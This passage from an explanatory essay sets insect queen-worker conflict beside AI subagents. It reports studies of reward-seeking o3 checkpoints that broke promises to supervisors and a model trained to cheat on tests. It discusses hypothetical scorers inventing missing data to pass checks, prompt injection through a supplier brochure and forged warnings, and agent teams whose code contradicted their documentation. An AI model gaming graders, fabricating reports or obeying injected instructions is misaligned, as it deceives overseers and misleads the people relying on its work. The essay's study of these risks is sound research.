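Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to pursue its grader's approval instead of the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary training because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker produces the same outputs as a model that follows the developers' intentions.

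The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believed about their preferences. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy was told that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the other, and the second copy was told the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it was told the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

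The documents had to name two authorities with opposed preferences. When documents in early trials described only one authority's preference, models tended to infer that others shared it, so a model trying to serve users would also have changed its style. The researchers then checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

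Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little.

A further test measured the model's honesty when it could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed.

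| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% was close to how often the late version broke the promise before it had read any documents. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected to earn reward. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

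The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The trend varied in strength from test to test, and they couldn't rule out that the two sets of documents differed in some way they had not considered. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always makes models reward-seeking.

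Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader, so an orchestrator that checks its subagents' reports could be one too. Suppose it sends back any supplier table with gaps. Reward-seeking scorers might then fill in a missing delivery record with a plausible figure. The tables would pass the check but mislead the orchestrator about the supplier. Five copies with the same learned tendency could all do this without exchanging messages.

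Explanations of why such traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It gives researchers a shared way to test these explanations.

One such explanation is that varied training favours reward-seeking. A trick for passing one kind of programming test earns reward only on that kind of test, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on nearly every task. The post *Physics of RL* supports this idea with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough, even when it is very rare at the outset. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor.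 The model is too simple to provide figures for commercial systems.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares reward-seeking with scheming, in which a model pursues reward only as a means to some long-term goal. Both apply one goal in every context, which may help them spread. But a schemer must also be able to recognise when reward no longer serves its goal. If training never uses that extra reasoning, the model may lose it and simply seek reward. If that is right, subagents are more likely to slant their reports to please a grader than to wait for a chance to carry out their own plan.

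### Short-lived loops and lasting tendencies

A sceptic can object that it makes no sense to speak of a subagent's interests. As Newport describes it, a subagent is only a short-lived prompt loop, so it will not exist later to benefit from any gain. Newport instead explains that long-running agents go astray because their goals get garbled, as a message does in the game of telephone. A program that chains thousands of prompts and automatically carries out every suggestion will almost certainly end up with a distorted version of the original goal.

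Newport's account fits the individual loop well, but an insect worker's behaviour doesn't depend on her having a future either. Most workers die without offspring, and their tendencies persist because the queen and other relatives carry the same genes. Similarly, a subagent's tendencies carry over to the next instance because both run on the same weights. If training has made a model prone to inflating its reports, every new scorer that runs on it starts with that tendency, even though it has no memory of earlier jobs.

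The experiment by Højmark and colleagues also avoids Newport's objection to inferring motives from a chain of thought, because it measures reward-seeking by changing a belief and observing whether behaviour changes with it. A commenter on Newport's essay defended talk of agents' goals on similar grounds, arguing that it summarises complicated behaviour in a way that yields testable predictions.

Garbled goals and learned tendencies should produce different errors. If goals are garbled over long chains of prompts, errors should grow with the length of the task, and five scorers working separately should often err in different directions. A learned tendency should appear even in short tasks and push all five scorers the same way, though a shared misreading would also do that. If the tendency is reward-seeking, it should also change when the scorers believe the grader rewards something else.

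The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that a system may be unsafe even if its models don't pursue consistent goals from one context to another, because many instances could go wrong together within a single context. It accepts that such failures are less dangerous than coordinated scheming would be. Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because current models lack consistent goals across contexts. This lack of consistency does limit what subagents can do together over time, since a subagent that starts with a fresh context can continue an earlier plan only if it finds a record of that plan in its brief, a file or a message from another agent.

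## How workers change what a colony produces

A worker may benefit from an outcome that the queen opposes but lack the power to bring it about. Beekman and Ratnieks, in *Power over reproduction in social Hymenoptera*, define power as "the ability to do or act". (Hymenoptera is the order of insects that includes ants, bees and wasps.) Kin selection theory predicts which outcome is best for the queen and which is best for the workers, but not which one the colony will produce. Beekman and Ratnieks presume that the more powerful side prevails. They suggest that information gives power in all these societies, as does the ability to reach and process food. Much else depends on the species' biology.

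Beekman, Komdeur and Ratnieks (2003), in *Reproductive conflicts in social animals*, compare egg-laying with live birth as an example. A mother carrying young inside her keeps them out of others' reach until birth, whereas an ant queen hands hers over to workers as eggs. Using power can also have drawbacks, so Helanterä and Ratnieks (2009), in *Sex allocation conflict in insect societies*, consider the drawbacks of manipulation alongside power, and expect that many colonies never fully resolve the conflict.

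### Control of the brood

Because workers feed and tend the larvae, they can change what the colony produces through their ordinary work, without fighting the queen or stopping her from laying. Sundström, Chapuisat and Keller (1996), in *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, showed this in the wood ant *Formica exsecta*, some of whose queens mate once and others several times. They compared the sex ratio of the queens' eggs with that of the brood the workers reared. Workers gain most from extra sisters when their queen has mated once, and they had killed males in favour of new queens in those colonies but not in colonies whose queen had mated several times.

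Workers in both kinds of colony handle the larvae, so both could kill males, but only those with a genetic reason to do so did, which led to a large difference between colonies. When Keller, Sundström and Chapuisat collected pupae in Finland in July 1995, colonies with multiply mated queens were raising mostly or only males. Only three such colonies of *F. exsecta* and four of its relative *F. truncorum* yielded enough queen pupae to study.

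Workers would save the most food by killing males early, but Chapuisat and colleagues (1997), in *Sex-ratio regulation*, found that they kept many male larvae until just before pupation. The researchers calculated that some of these larvae had grown too large for workers to gain by replacing them with new females. It was also too late to start raising new females, because the ants all mate within a short period. The workers were therefore reducing the brood rather than replacing males with females. Chapuisat and colleagues think a food shortage probably prompted the killing, and that workers may have fed the males to female larvae, which grow fastest in their last stage.

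Workers of the ant *Leptothorax acervorum* change their colony's sex ratio by influencing whether female larvae become workers or queens. A fertilised egg can become either, and in many species the food that workers give the larva determines which. Hammond, Bruford and Bourke (2002), in *Ant workers selfishly bias sex ratios by manipulating female development*, found that workers reared mainly queens in colonies with a single queen, where they were much more closely related to females than to males, and mainly males in colonies with several queens. Workers can also interfere after the brood has grown up. Rosset and Chapuisat (2006), in *Sex Allocation Conflict in Ants*, mention wasp workers that keep adult males from feeding.

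In the supplier example, the five scorers have this kind of control because only they read the bids, and they can sway the decision through the scores the orchestrator asked for.

### What the queen can withhold

The queen has power too, because she controls whether each egg is fertilised and so whether it can become a female. Passera, Aron and colleagues tested this in *Queen control of sex ratio in fire ants* (2001), using *Solenopsis invicta*, a fire ant in which some colonies raise mostly males and others mostly new queens. They swapped queens between the two kinds of colony but left the workers. Wong reports in *Fire Ant Queens Call the Shots in Battle of the Sexes* that within five weeks each colony's sex ratio matched that of its new queen's former colony. The two kinds of queen also laid very different proportions of male and female eggs.

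Differences in the workers' interests can't explain this reversal. Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008) note in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera* that these colonies don't differ in how much more closely workers are related to females than to males. Workers in the male-producing colonies therefore had as much to gain from extra sisters as those in the others, but they seem to have lacked female eggs.

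*Sex-ratio conflict between queens and workers in eusocial Hymenoptera* (Helms, Reuter and Keller, 2005) explains that workers gain from killing males only if the queen lays more eggs than the colony can rear. Otherwise, each death leaves the colony with one fewer offspring. The paper's simulations assume that she lays five times as many eggs as the colony can rear, such as 100 eggs when there is enough food for 20 larvae. Workers kill some of the males and then rear the two sexes in the proportions that remain.

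| Female eggs | Male eggs | Males killed | New queens reared | Males reared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

If a queen lays 100 eggs and the colony can raise 20 of them, the workers' influence depends on how many eggs are female. When half are female, workers can fill the whole brood with sisters by killing males. When only a tenth are female, workers can raise at most ten sisters, which leaves room for ten males. Killing those males too would halve what the colony produces. When none are female, workers cannot raise any sisters.

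Wong called it a mystery that fire ant queens, who are equally related to their sons and daughters, should prefer either. Helms and colleagues offer a possible answer. In their simulations, the advantages of biasing the sex ratio often grow faster than the disadvantages, so extreme strategies do better than intermediate ones. A population can then end up with some queens that lay mostly males and others that don't bias their eggs at all, even if every colony has the same family structure. Finding colonies that specialise in one sex is therefore not enough to show that workers are responding to relatedness, and biologists also need to know the sex ratio of the queens' eggs.

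Rosset and Chapuisat used genetic markers to sex the eggs in 31 specialised colonies of the ant *Formica selysi* in Switzerland. In the 17 colonies that produced mostly males, 99% of the eggs were male, and in the 14 that produced mostly females, 91% were female. In 13 colonies they found only male eggs and only male pupae. Yet across the sample the proportion of females rose between egg and pupa, which suggests that workers were still killing some males. They thought it unlikely that males had simply died more often, given findings in other ants.

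Across the whole population, colonies invested 1.36 times as much in new queens as in males, which is between the 1:1 ratio that is best for queens and the 1.87:1 that was best for an average worker in this population. By Fisher's argument, a queen would still gain 36% more from a unit spent on sons than from one spent on daughters. An average worker would gain about 37% more from a unit spent on sisters than from one spent on brothers, because 1.87 divided by 1.36 is about 1.37. Neither side has reached its best ratio, and both have about the same incentive to push further. An intermediate ratio can also arise if one side has full control but loses a lot by using it. However, male-producing colonies were about as productive as female-producing ones, so these queens don't seem to lose much by laying mostly males.

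*F. selysi* queens get some of their power from laying the eggs that become new queens and males in spring, and those that become workers later in the season. This lets them withhold female eggs in spring without depriving the colony of workers. If a colony raises workers and new queens at the same time, the queen has to supply female eggs, and workers may be able to rear some of them as queens. A queen also loses power if she shares the nest with other queens. More of a queen's offspring will then survive if she lays the sex that workers prefer, so Rosset and Chapuisat expect competition among queens to favour the workers.

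### What each side knows

To act in their own interest, workers need to know which outcome serves it. A queen mates before her first workers are born and stores the sperm for life, so the workers can only infer how many mates she had from the colony's genetic variation. They should find it much easier to notice that a daughter has replaced her, and this replacement also changes their interests more. Workers then raise their sister's young and are related by 3/8 to both her sons and her daughters, so the female-to-male ratio they prefer falls from 3:1 to 1:1.

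In 19 of the 25 species or populations that biologists had studied, colonies differed in sex allocation as predicted from workers' interests. To measure how strong the effect was, Meunier and colleagues combined quantitative results from seven species. Differences in relatedness accounted for 20.9% of the variation in sex allocation among colonies, so most of the variation had other causes, even where workers can influence the ratio. The share was about 30% in three sweat bees in which daughters replaced queens, and about 14% in three ants and a bumblebee in which the queen's number of mates varied. Poor information among workers would produce a gap in that direction, but with so few species it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54).

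Information about her brood helps a queen only if it reaches her in time to act. *F. exsecta* queens lay the eggs for new queens and males from late April to the end of May, according to Keller and colleagues, and begin laying worker eggs in late May. Workers kill the males only when the larvae are nearly full-grown. By then, even a queen who could tell her sons were missing would have no time to replace them before the mating season. *F. selysi* queens don't have this problem, because their most effective countermeasure comes before the workers interfere with the brood.

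The scorers would have a similar advantage, because they would know which complaints they had discounted, while the orchestrator would see only a score of 7 and a sentence about late deliveries.

### Workers' sons in stingless bees

Workers can also replace the queen's sons with their own. Stingless bees are a good test of how much they do this, because a colony usually has one queen who has mated once. Even workers that don't lay eggs should then prefer another worker's son to the queen's.

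*Conflict over male parentage in stingless bees* (2004) compiles the available data on who mothers the males. Workers commonly have sons, but less often than that preference would suggest. Workers in the genus *Melipona* often reproduce, while those in *Plebeia* and the Australian species seldom or never do. The review compares several explanations, including control by the queen, an arms race between her and the workers, and the labour lost to reproductive competition. It concludes that the conflict is continuing and its outcome in each species depends on the advantages and disadvantages of worker reproduction.

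In *Melipona*, workers who replace the queen's eggs with their own may do unusually little harm to the colony, because many of the eggs they replace would have become surplus queens, which are of little use to it. This remains a conjecture. Worker reproduction is frequent among *Melipona* species partly because they share ancestry, so the species don't count as independent confirmations.

A subagent that scores suppliers would lose little by changing an 8 to a 7 if the change took no extra work and didn't affect its own reward.

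### Workers' sons in bumblebees

Most bumblebee colonies also have one queen who has mated once, but the share of males that workers mother varies far more than relatedness does. In *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*, Huth-Schwarz, León and colleagues (2011) traced the parentage of up to 24 males from each of five colonies in southern Mexico. They identified workers' sons by gene variants from the queen's mate, which the queen's own sons can't inherit. After correcting for workers' sons who hadn't inherited such a variant, they estimated that workers had mothered 85% of the males. They also compiled figures for other species.

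| Bumblebee species | Share of males with worker mothers |
|---|---|
| *Bombus atratus* | 90% |
| *B. wilmattae* | 85% |
| *B. deuteronymus* | 30–50% |
| *B. hypnorum* | 20% |
| *B. melanopygus* | 19% |
| *B. ignitus* | 5% |
| *B. terrestris* | under 5% |

The *B. atratus* figure is less reliable than the *B. wilmattae* figure because it comes from watching which bees laid eggs, and many eggs never become adults. In one set of *B. terrestris* colonies, 38% of workers laid eggs, yet the queens mothered 95.7% of the males. An earlier study of three colonies found that the queen ate almost all the workers' eggs. Other workers also destroy them.

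A *B. terrestris* queen can defend her share of the males in this way because she can find the contested eggs. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes a hypothesis that, as colonies grow, any one individual becomes less able to dominate the others by force. But size can't be the whole explanation for *B. wilmattae*, since two of the colonies in which workers mothered most of the males had only 52 and 75 workers when the researchers took them apart.

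In at least four of the five colonies, the *B. wilmattae* workers succeeded while their queen was still alive. The males sampled from these colonies came from eggs laid five weeks to two months before she died. Few workers took part. Between four and eight in each colony had sons among the males sampled, and the researchers estimated that about 4% of workers in four of the colonies had a son who reached adulthood. Huth-Schwarz and colleagues didn't observe the bees' behaviour, so they couldn't tell whether these workers had destroyed the queen's eggs or whether she had tolerated theirs. The study also covered only five colonies from around one village, so it can't establish whether tropical bumblebees in general differ from temperate ones.

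### Why the conflict comes late

Bumblebee colonies last a single season, and for most of it the workers help the colony grow. In *B. terrestris*, open conflict breaks out only in the last stage, which biologists call the competition phase. Queen and workers then attack one another and eat one another's eggs, and workers sometimes kill the queen. Relatedness stays the same at that point, so some other change must trigger the conflict.

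Workers lay eggs late in the season partly because they have less to lose by then. Suppose a worker could replace four of the queen's sons with her own if she stopped foraging. Her genetic gain would be 4 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1. Suppose also that her foraging would let the colony rear one more sibling every ten days, and that she is related to these siblings by 1/2 on average. With 40 days of the season left, she would give up four siblings, a genetic loss of 2. With ten days left, she would give up one, a loss of 1/2. Laying gives her a net genetic gain once fewer than 20 days remain. This calculation understates the loss earlier in the season, because some of those siblings would be workers who would help rear still more.

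Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, compare young and large colonies of *Camponotus floridanus*. In a small, young colony each worker makes up a larger share of the workforce, and the colony is more likely to die. They report from unpublished observations that young colonies raise no males and that their workers lack developed ovaries, although the workers are as closely related as those in large colonies. They suggest that workers in young colonies voluntarily refrain from reproducing because they have more to gain from the colony's growth. In large colonies workers remove one another's eggs.

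The season also affects who has power over which decision. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* (Avila, Fromhage and Lehmann, 2019) models a colony that first raises only workers and then switches to raising new queens and males. The queen chooses between male and female eggs, and the workers choose whether female larvae become workers or queens. In the model, the queen wins the conflict over sex allocation, but the workers determine when the colony stops growing and therefore how large it gets. The conflict leads them to switch earlier, which reduces the colony's output. The model doesn't let workers divert food from male to female brood, as *F. exsecta* workers may do, so it can't show that queens would win where workers have that option.

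Conflict in a bumblebee colony may depend less on the date than on the state of the nest. *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee* reports experiments in which researchers limited *Bombus impatiens* colonies to 30 or 90 workers. Workers' ovaries were more active in the larger colonies, which the study attributes to colony size, crowding or the amount of brood. *Nest wax triggers worker reproduction in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* identifies wax as another cue. Since colonies grow as the season advances, conflict that appears to depend on the date may instead depend on colony size.

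In the supplier example, the equivalent of a late stage would be the last round of scoring, when the subagents have no later work to jeopardise and the orchestrator has no time to rerun the comparison.

*B. terrestris* workers wait until they have little to lose before they challenge the queen. The challenge is still conspicuous, and they mother few of the males because the queen is there to eat their eggs. *F. exsecta* workers meet no such resistance when they kill male larvae, which are already in their care.

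## Why workers heed the queen, and when they kill or replace her

In many species few workers lay eggs while the queen is present, even where they would gain genetically by replacing her sons with their own. In a small colony, the queen can enforce this herself by attacking workers that lay or by eating their eggs. A honey bee queen can't do this among tens of thousands of workers, so biologists long assumed that she used pheromones, chemicals that one animal releases and that change how others of its species behave or develop. On this view, a queen sterilised her daughters against their own interests.

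### Control or signal

Keller and Nonacs (1993), in *The role of queen pheromones in social insects*, argued that nobody had conclusively demonstrated that queens control workers through pheromones, and that it was hard to see how such control could have evolved. They thought workers were more likely responding to honest information about the queen in ways that helped pass on their own genes. They proposed calling a pheromone's influence "control" if workers act against their own interests, "signal" if the response benefits them, and "effect" if nobody knows which.

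Workers should evolve resistance to control by the queen. Suppose a pheromone stops workers from laying when laying would spread more copies of their genes. A worker with a mutation that makes her insensitive to it will have sons, and the mutation will spread. Queens that produce a larger dose or a new compound then do better, until workers evolve resistance to that too. A signal that workers benefit from heeding doesn't start this arms race. If other workers would destroy most of her eggs, or if laying would harm the colony more than it would benefit her, a worker who ignores the pheromone does worse than one who responds, so mutations that block the response die out.

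Benvenuto and Lorenzi (2023), in *Social regulation of reproduction*, point out that an arms race should have kept producing new compounds, but queen pheromones have changed remarkably little. Much of the evidence comes from *Conserved class of queen pheromones stops social insect workers from reproducing* (Van Oystaeyen and colleagues, 2014). They identified the first queen pheromones known to make workers sterile in a wasp, a bumblebee and a desert ant, and compiled data on chemicals that mark fertile females in 64 species. Wasps, ants and some bees seem to use saturated hydrocarbons that don't readily evaporate as queen pheromones, although their societies evolved independently. Van Oystaeyen and colleagues infer that these pheromones evolved from signals used by solitary ancestors. A solitary insect has no workers to suppress, so the compounds must first have had some other function.

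Honey bee workers also spread their queen's pheromone through the hive (Heinze and d'Ettorre 2009, *Honest and dishonest communication in social Hymenoptera*). This would be odd if the pheromone harmed them.

This evidence favours the signal view but does not settle the question for every species. An experiment can show that a pheromone stops workers from developing ovaries, but this does not establish whether those workers would have done better by laying eggs.

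### When a queen's control can last

Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017), in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, turned the dispute into a question about two genes. The first acts in queens. It raises the share of males that the queen mothers from p to p′ and changes the colony's output from r to r′. It takes over the population if

r′/r > 1 − (p′ − p) / (2(1 + p′))

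The right-hand side is below 1 whenever the queen's share rises, so control can spread even if it makes colonies less productive. A queen can still benefit despite some loss of productivity because she is more closely related to her own sons than to her workers' sons. The number of males she mates with does not affect this condition.

The second gene acts in workers and makes them immune to the queen's pheromone, so they lay eggs again. If this gene can spread, the queen was coercing the workers, who were better off resisting; otherwise the pheromone was an honest signal and they were better off complying. The thresholds below assume that the queen mated once, that her control ends all worker reproduction, and that colony output changes in proportion to the share of workers that stop laying. Output is given as a percentage of what the colony produced before.

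| Males the queen mothered before control | Control takes over if output is above | Workers no longer gain by resisting if output is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 129% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 113% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 102.5% |

The last column assumes that the resistance gene is recessive, but a dominant one raises the figures by less than a percentage point. If control leaves output unchanged, at 100%, then in every row control takes over and workers then evolve resistance. If the queen mates with two males instead of one, the 129% rises to 144%, because workers who are less closely related have more reason to lay eggs.

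Olejarz and colleagues conclude that queens and workers have probably gone through repeated arms races, because many mutations would have changed a colony's output only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with such stable pheromones, but they also describe how a race could end. Their model lets a single mutation undo the queen's control, which may be unrealistic if she uses several compounds or also eats workers' eggs. Workers that can't lay may also evolve to become better helpers, raising the colony's output until selection no longer favors resistance and the pheromone that began as a means of control has become a signal.

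### Killing the queen to replace her sons

Workers of the yellowjacket wasp *Dolichovespula arenaria* sometimes kill their queen. The biologist Kevin Loope continuously filmed 18 colonies in a laboratory and recorded three killings, according to Live Science's *Revolt in the Hive*. He also collected 31 mature colonies from the wild and analysed the genes of workers from 21 of them. Of the 31 colonies, 13 showed signs of a killing, such as having no queen.

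*Queen killing is linked to high worker-worker relatedness in a social wasp* (Loope, 2015) reports that killings were strongly associated with high relatedness among workers. Until she dies, the queen lays many male eggs, eats workers' eggs and attacks workers that lay. In UC Riverside's *Study spells out why some insects kill their mothers* (2015), Loope says the main advantage of killing her is that it lets the killer's sisters lay. If the workers are full sisters, even a killer that never lays an egg benefits, because her sisters' sons replace the queen's.

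In Loope's data on twice-mated queens, those who had used mostly one male's sperm, and whose workers were therefore more closely related, were more likely to have been killed by their workers. This counts against the possibility that queens that mate with more males survive longer for some unrelated reason, such as better health. But the evidence is weaker for wild colonies than for filmed ones, because a missing queen may have died of something else.

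It is also unclear how workers could judge their relatedness. Loope suggested to Live Science that workers' scents might vary less in colonies with a single father. But in the Saxon wasp, a member of the same genus, scents seemed to contain too little information for workers to judge relatedness.

Workers sometimes kill a queen that is still laying female eggs, even though they lose valuable sisters by doing so.

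### Executions in an ant colony that could last for years

In a colony that lives for many years, workers should have even more to lose, because only the queen can produce more females. But in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, Giehr and Heinze (2021) found that workers of *Temnothorax crassispinus*, whose colonies have a single queen who mates once, often kill her or drive her out. They collected 436 colonies around Regensburg, Germany, in spring 2016, and 320 had a queen. Workers killed or expelled the queen in 119 of these, one to six weeks after collection. Some workers bit queens' legs or cut off their limbs or heads, and workers stopped expelled queens from returning.

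Over the next four weeks these colonies lost more workers and brood than colonies that kept their queens. The following year, the queenless colonies that the researchers examined produced a median of 94 males, compared with 47 in those that still had a queen. In 2018 and 2019 both groups produced about the same number of males, but those from queenless colonies must have been workers' sons. About half the colonies in each group survived until summer 2019.

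Failing health doesn't seem to explain the attacks. They came in spring, when queens were resuming egg production. In an earlier study, workers had groomed diseased and dying queens without attacking them. When Giehr and Heinze watched 22 surviving colonies again in 2020, they found two recently dead queens whose feet had been cut off. Both had full stores of sperm and developing eggs.

Some victims may have been intruders, because queens of this species sometimes take over other queens' colonies. Of 27 attacked queens tested genetically, 16 were not the mother of most of the workers, compared with 8 of 30 queens in natural colonies sampled that summer. Giehr and Heinze report that this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.103) and conclude that workers didn't single out unrelated queens. But applying the test they name to those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, so workers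 may have attacked intruders more readily. Still, the other 11 attacked queens were probably the mothers of most of their attackers.

Giehr and Heinze couldn't completely rule out that the attacks were a delayed reaction to being moved into artificial nests, although they never saw attacks in more than 80 colonies collected in summer. They leave open whether workers kill queens as an evolved strategy or in response to queens weakened by a warming climate.

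### Replacing a queen whose signal weakens

Honey bee workers replace a failing queen by building special cells and rearing new queens in them. This is dangerous for the colony. *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production* (McAfee, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which colonies that did this were 3.1 times as likely to die within the next 50 days. But a colony can't keep its numbers up for long if its queen falters, since she may lay 850 to 3,200 eggs a day in peak season.

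McAfee and colleagues investigated how workers notice that their queen is failing. They measured seven pheromone components in the heads of 27 caged queens, some of which they had infected with two common viruses. Only methyl oleate fell significantly as the amount of virus rose. In 29 queens taken from working colonies, methyl oleate rose with ovary mass but showed no significant direct link to virus levels. The team then compared ten queens whose confinement restricted their laying with ten that laid freely. The confined queens had smaller ovaries and less methyl oleate, even though the team had not infected them. A virus therefore probably lowers methyl oleate by shrinking the ovaries, and workers may be detecting reduced fertility rather than infection.

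To test whether workers respond to methyl oleate, the researchers used 30 colonies without queens. Ten received no pheromone, ten received a commercial blend that lacks methyl oleate, and ten received that blend with methyl oleate added. Colonies given the full mixture built significantly fewer queen cells than those given nothing. The commercial blend alone had an intermediate effect that wasn't significant. Methyl oleate therefore probably contributes to the effect, but a significant result for one mixture and not the other doesn't prove that the two differ. The researchers also didn't restore methyl oleate to an infected queen to see whether her workers would then keep her.

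McAfee and colleagues acknowledge that the finding fits both sides of the older debate, since a weaker pheromone could either inform workers or release them from control. The signal view seems to explain it better, because the compound follows the queen's fertility and workers benefit from replacing her when her fertility declines. A queen with shrunken ovaries also can't easily fake the signal if its production depends on ovary size.

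### Killing the queen on a false alarm

Workers respond to a chemical cue but cannot check its source. When experimenters coated workers' eggs with hydrocarbons from the queen in the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, other workers destroyed fewer of them.

Some parasitic ants exploit this weakness. Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* describes a 2025 study by Taku Shimada and colleagues of two species whose young queens take over the colonies of other ants. Shimada and Yuji Tanaka, both amateur ant keepers, observed them in captive colonies. They first housed each invading queen overnight with a few host workers and cocoons, so that she picked up the colony's scent and could get past its guards. Once inside, she approached the resident queen and sprayed her with abdominal fluid.

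An invading *Lasius orientalis* queen sprayed the resident queen about 15 times over 20 hours, and the workers killed the resident queen, their mother, after four days. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* reports that an *L. umbratus* queen needed only two sprays, and the resident queen was dead in half a day. The workers then accepted the invader, who began laying eggs for them to raise.

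The researchers suspect that the fluid is formic acid, which these ants use for defence and recognise as a sign of danger, but they have not yet tested synthetic formic acid on its own. Keizo Takasuka, the study's last author, explains in Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026) that the fluid makes workers mistake their mother for a threat. The two parasites became parasitic independently, so this tactic appears to have evolved twice.

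The outcome is disastrous for the workers' genes, because the workers lose their only source of sisters and spend the rest of their lives raising an unrelated queen's young. By contrast, wasp workers can benefit from killing their queen, and honey bees get a more fertile queen when they replace theirs. The parasite passes as a member of the colony and makes the resident queen seem dangerous, without ever having to imitate that queen.

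### Judging whether an instruction is genuine

A subagent faces a related problem when it must judge whether an instruction really comes from its orchestrator. This is only an analogy. No experiments on AI agents support it, and it fits some of these cases better than others.

The wasps that kill their queen for genetic gain have the weakest counterpart among subagents. They know who their queen is, and a subagent that gains from disobeying may likewise correctly identify who sent the order. At most, reward might make it more likely to doubt that an inconvenient instruction is genuine. For example, a scorer trained to complete its supplier table might dismiss a real order to stop as a forgery.

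An orchestrator with an overloaded context is partly like a failing honey bee queen. It might send a brief that contradicts itself, and a subagent would be right to question it. But the contradiction is poor evidence about who wrote the brief, since a forger may write more clearly than a confused orchestrator. Methyl oleate is informative because it depends on the queen's ovaries, whereas anyone can copy an orchestrator's wording. To verify a message's origin, a subagent would need something a forger can't reproduce, such as a label that the program running the agents attaches to each message.

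The parasitic ants have the closest counterpart in AI systems, because a subagent reads its brief, the suppliers' documents and other agents' messages as text in a single context. An instruction hidden in supplier B's brochure could therefore pass for an update to the brief. A forged warning that an attacker had taken over the orchestrator, and that scorers should disregard its next message, would be closer to the ants' trick. If all five scorers believed it, they would all reject a genuine instruction while trying to protect the company. Subagents might also follow a leader that doesn't pretend to be the orchestrator, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they took assignments from an unofficial leader.

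## How subagents can shift a shared result

Subagents can shift a shared result even if none of them has that outcome as a goal. They can also coordinate tacitly, as ant workers do when they kill male larvae, or agree over a side channel, a route their operators did not intend for exchanging information. Researchers have tested all three possibilities in experiments, though few included an orchestrator.

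### Outcomes that no agent intends

Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Both ran on the same model, so any difference between them had to come from how the agents worked together.

Ten of the tasks took place in a simulated consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and a communication director wrote the final proposal. Shen and colleagues based the tasks on major enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each client wanted something that had tempted real companies to break the law. A regional bank, for example, asked for ways to make its consumer loans more profitable. Other language models graded each proposal for business value and for ethics, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The ethics criteria came from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave.

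In the other two tasks, a project manager agent split a software job among coding agents, which approved one another's work. One job was a system for recommending news articles, and the other was a policy for treating hospital patients who might have sepsis. These tasks needed no graders, because the researchers could run the finished programs on new data. For the news system, they weighed views against the share of misinformation, and for the sepsis policy, they weighed the cost per patient against the share of cases missed.

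With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused the job more often and a refusal earned top marks for ethics. When the researchers left out refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. They also had crowdworkers rate 74 proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing which system had written them. The single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38.

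Shen and colleagues report one of the widest gaps between the single agent and the team for the bank's task. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, many of them poor, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team, which scored 0.8 and 0.35, proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and preparing documents to defend the strategy to regulators.

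The bank's team pursued the profit its client wanted, so it did not subvert anyone. The news task comes closer to subversion. The brief was to get as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5% of the 50 recommended articles. In one pair of runs, misinformation made up 20% of the single agent's recommendations and 88% of the team's. The team's documentation described a system that minimised misinformation, though with a target of under 20% instead of 5%, but its code prioritised the articles with the highest misinformation scores. Different agents had written the documentation and the code, and neither could see the other's work. A project manager who read only the documentation would have thought the system minimised misinformation when it actually promoted it, although no agent had set out to deceive anyone.

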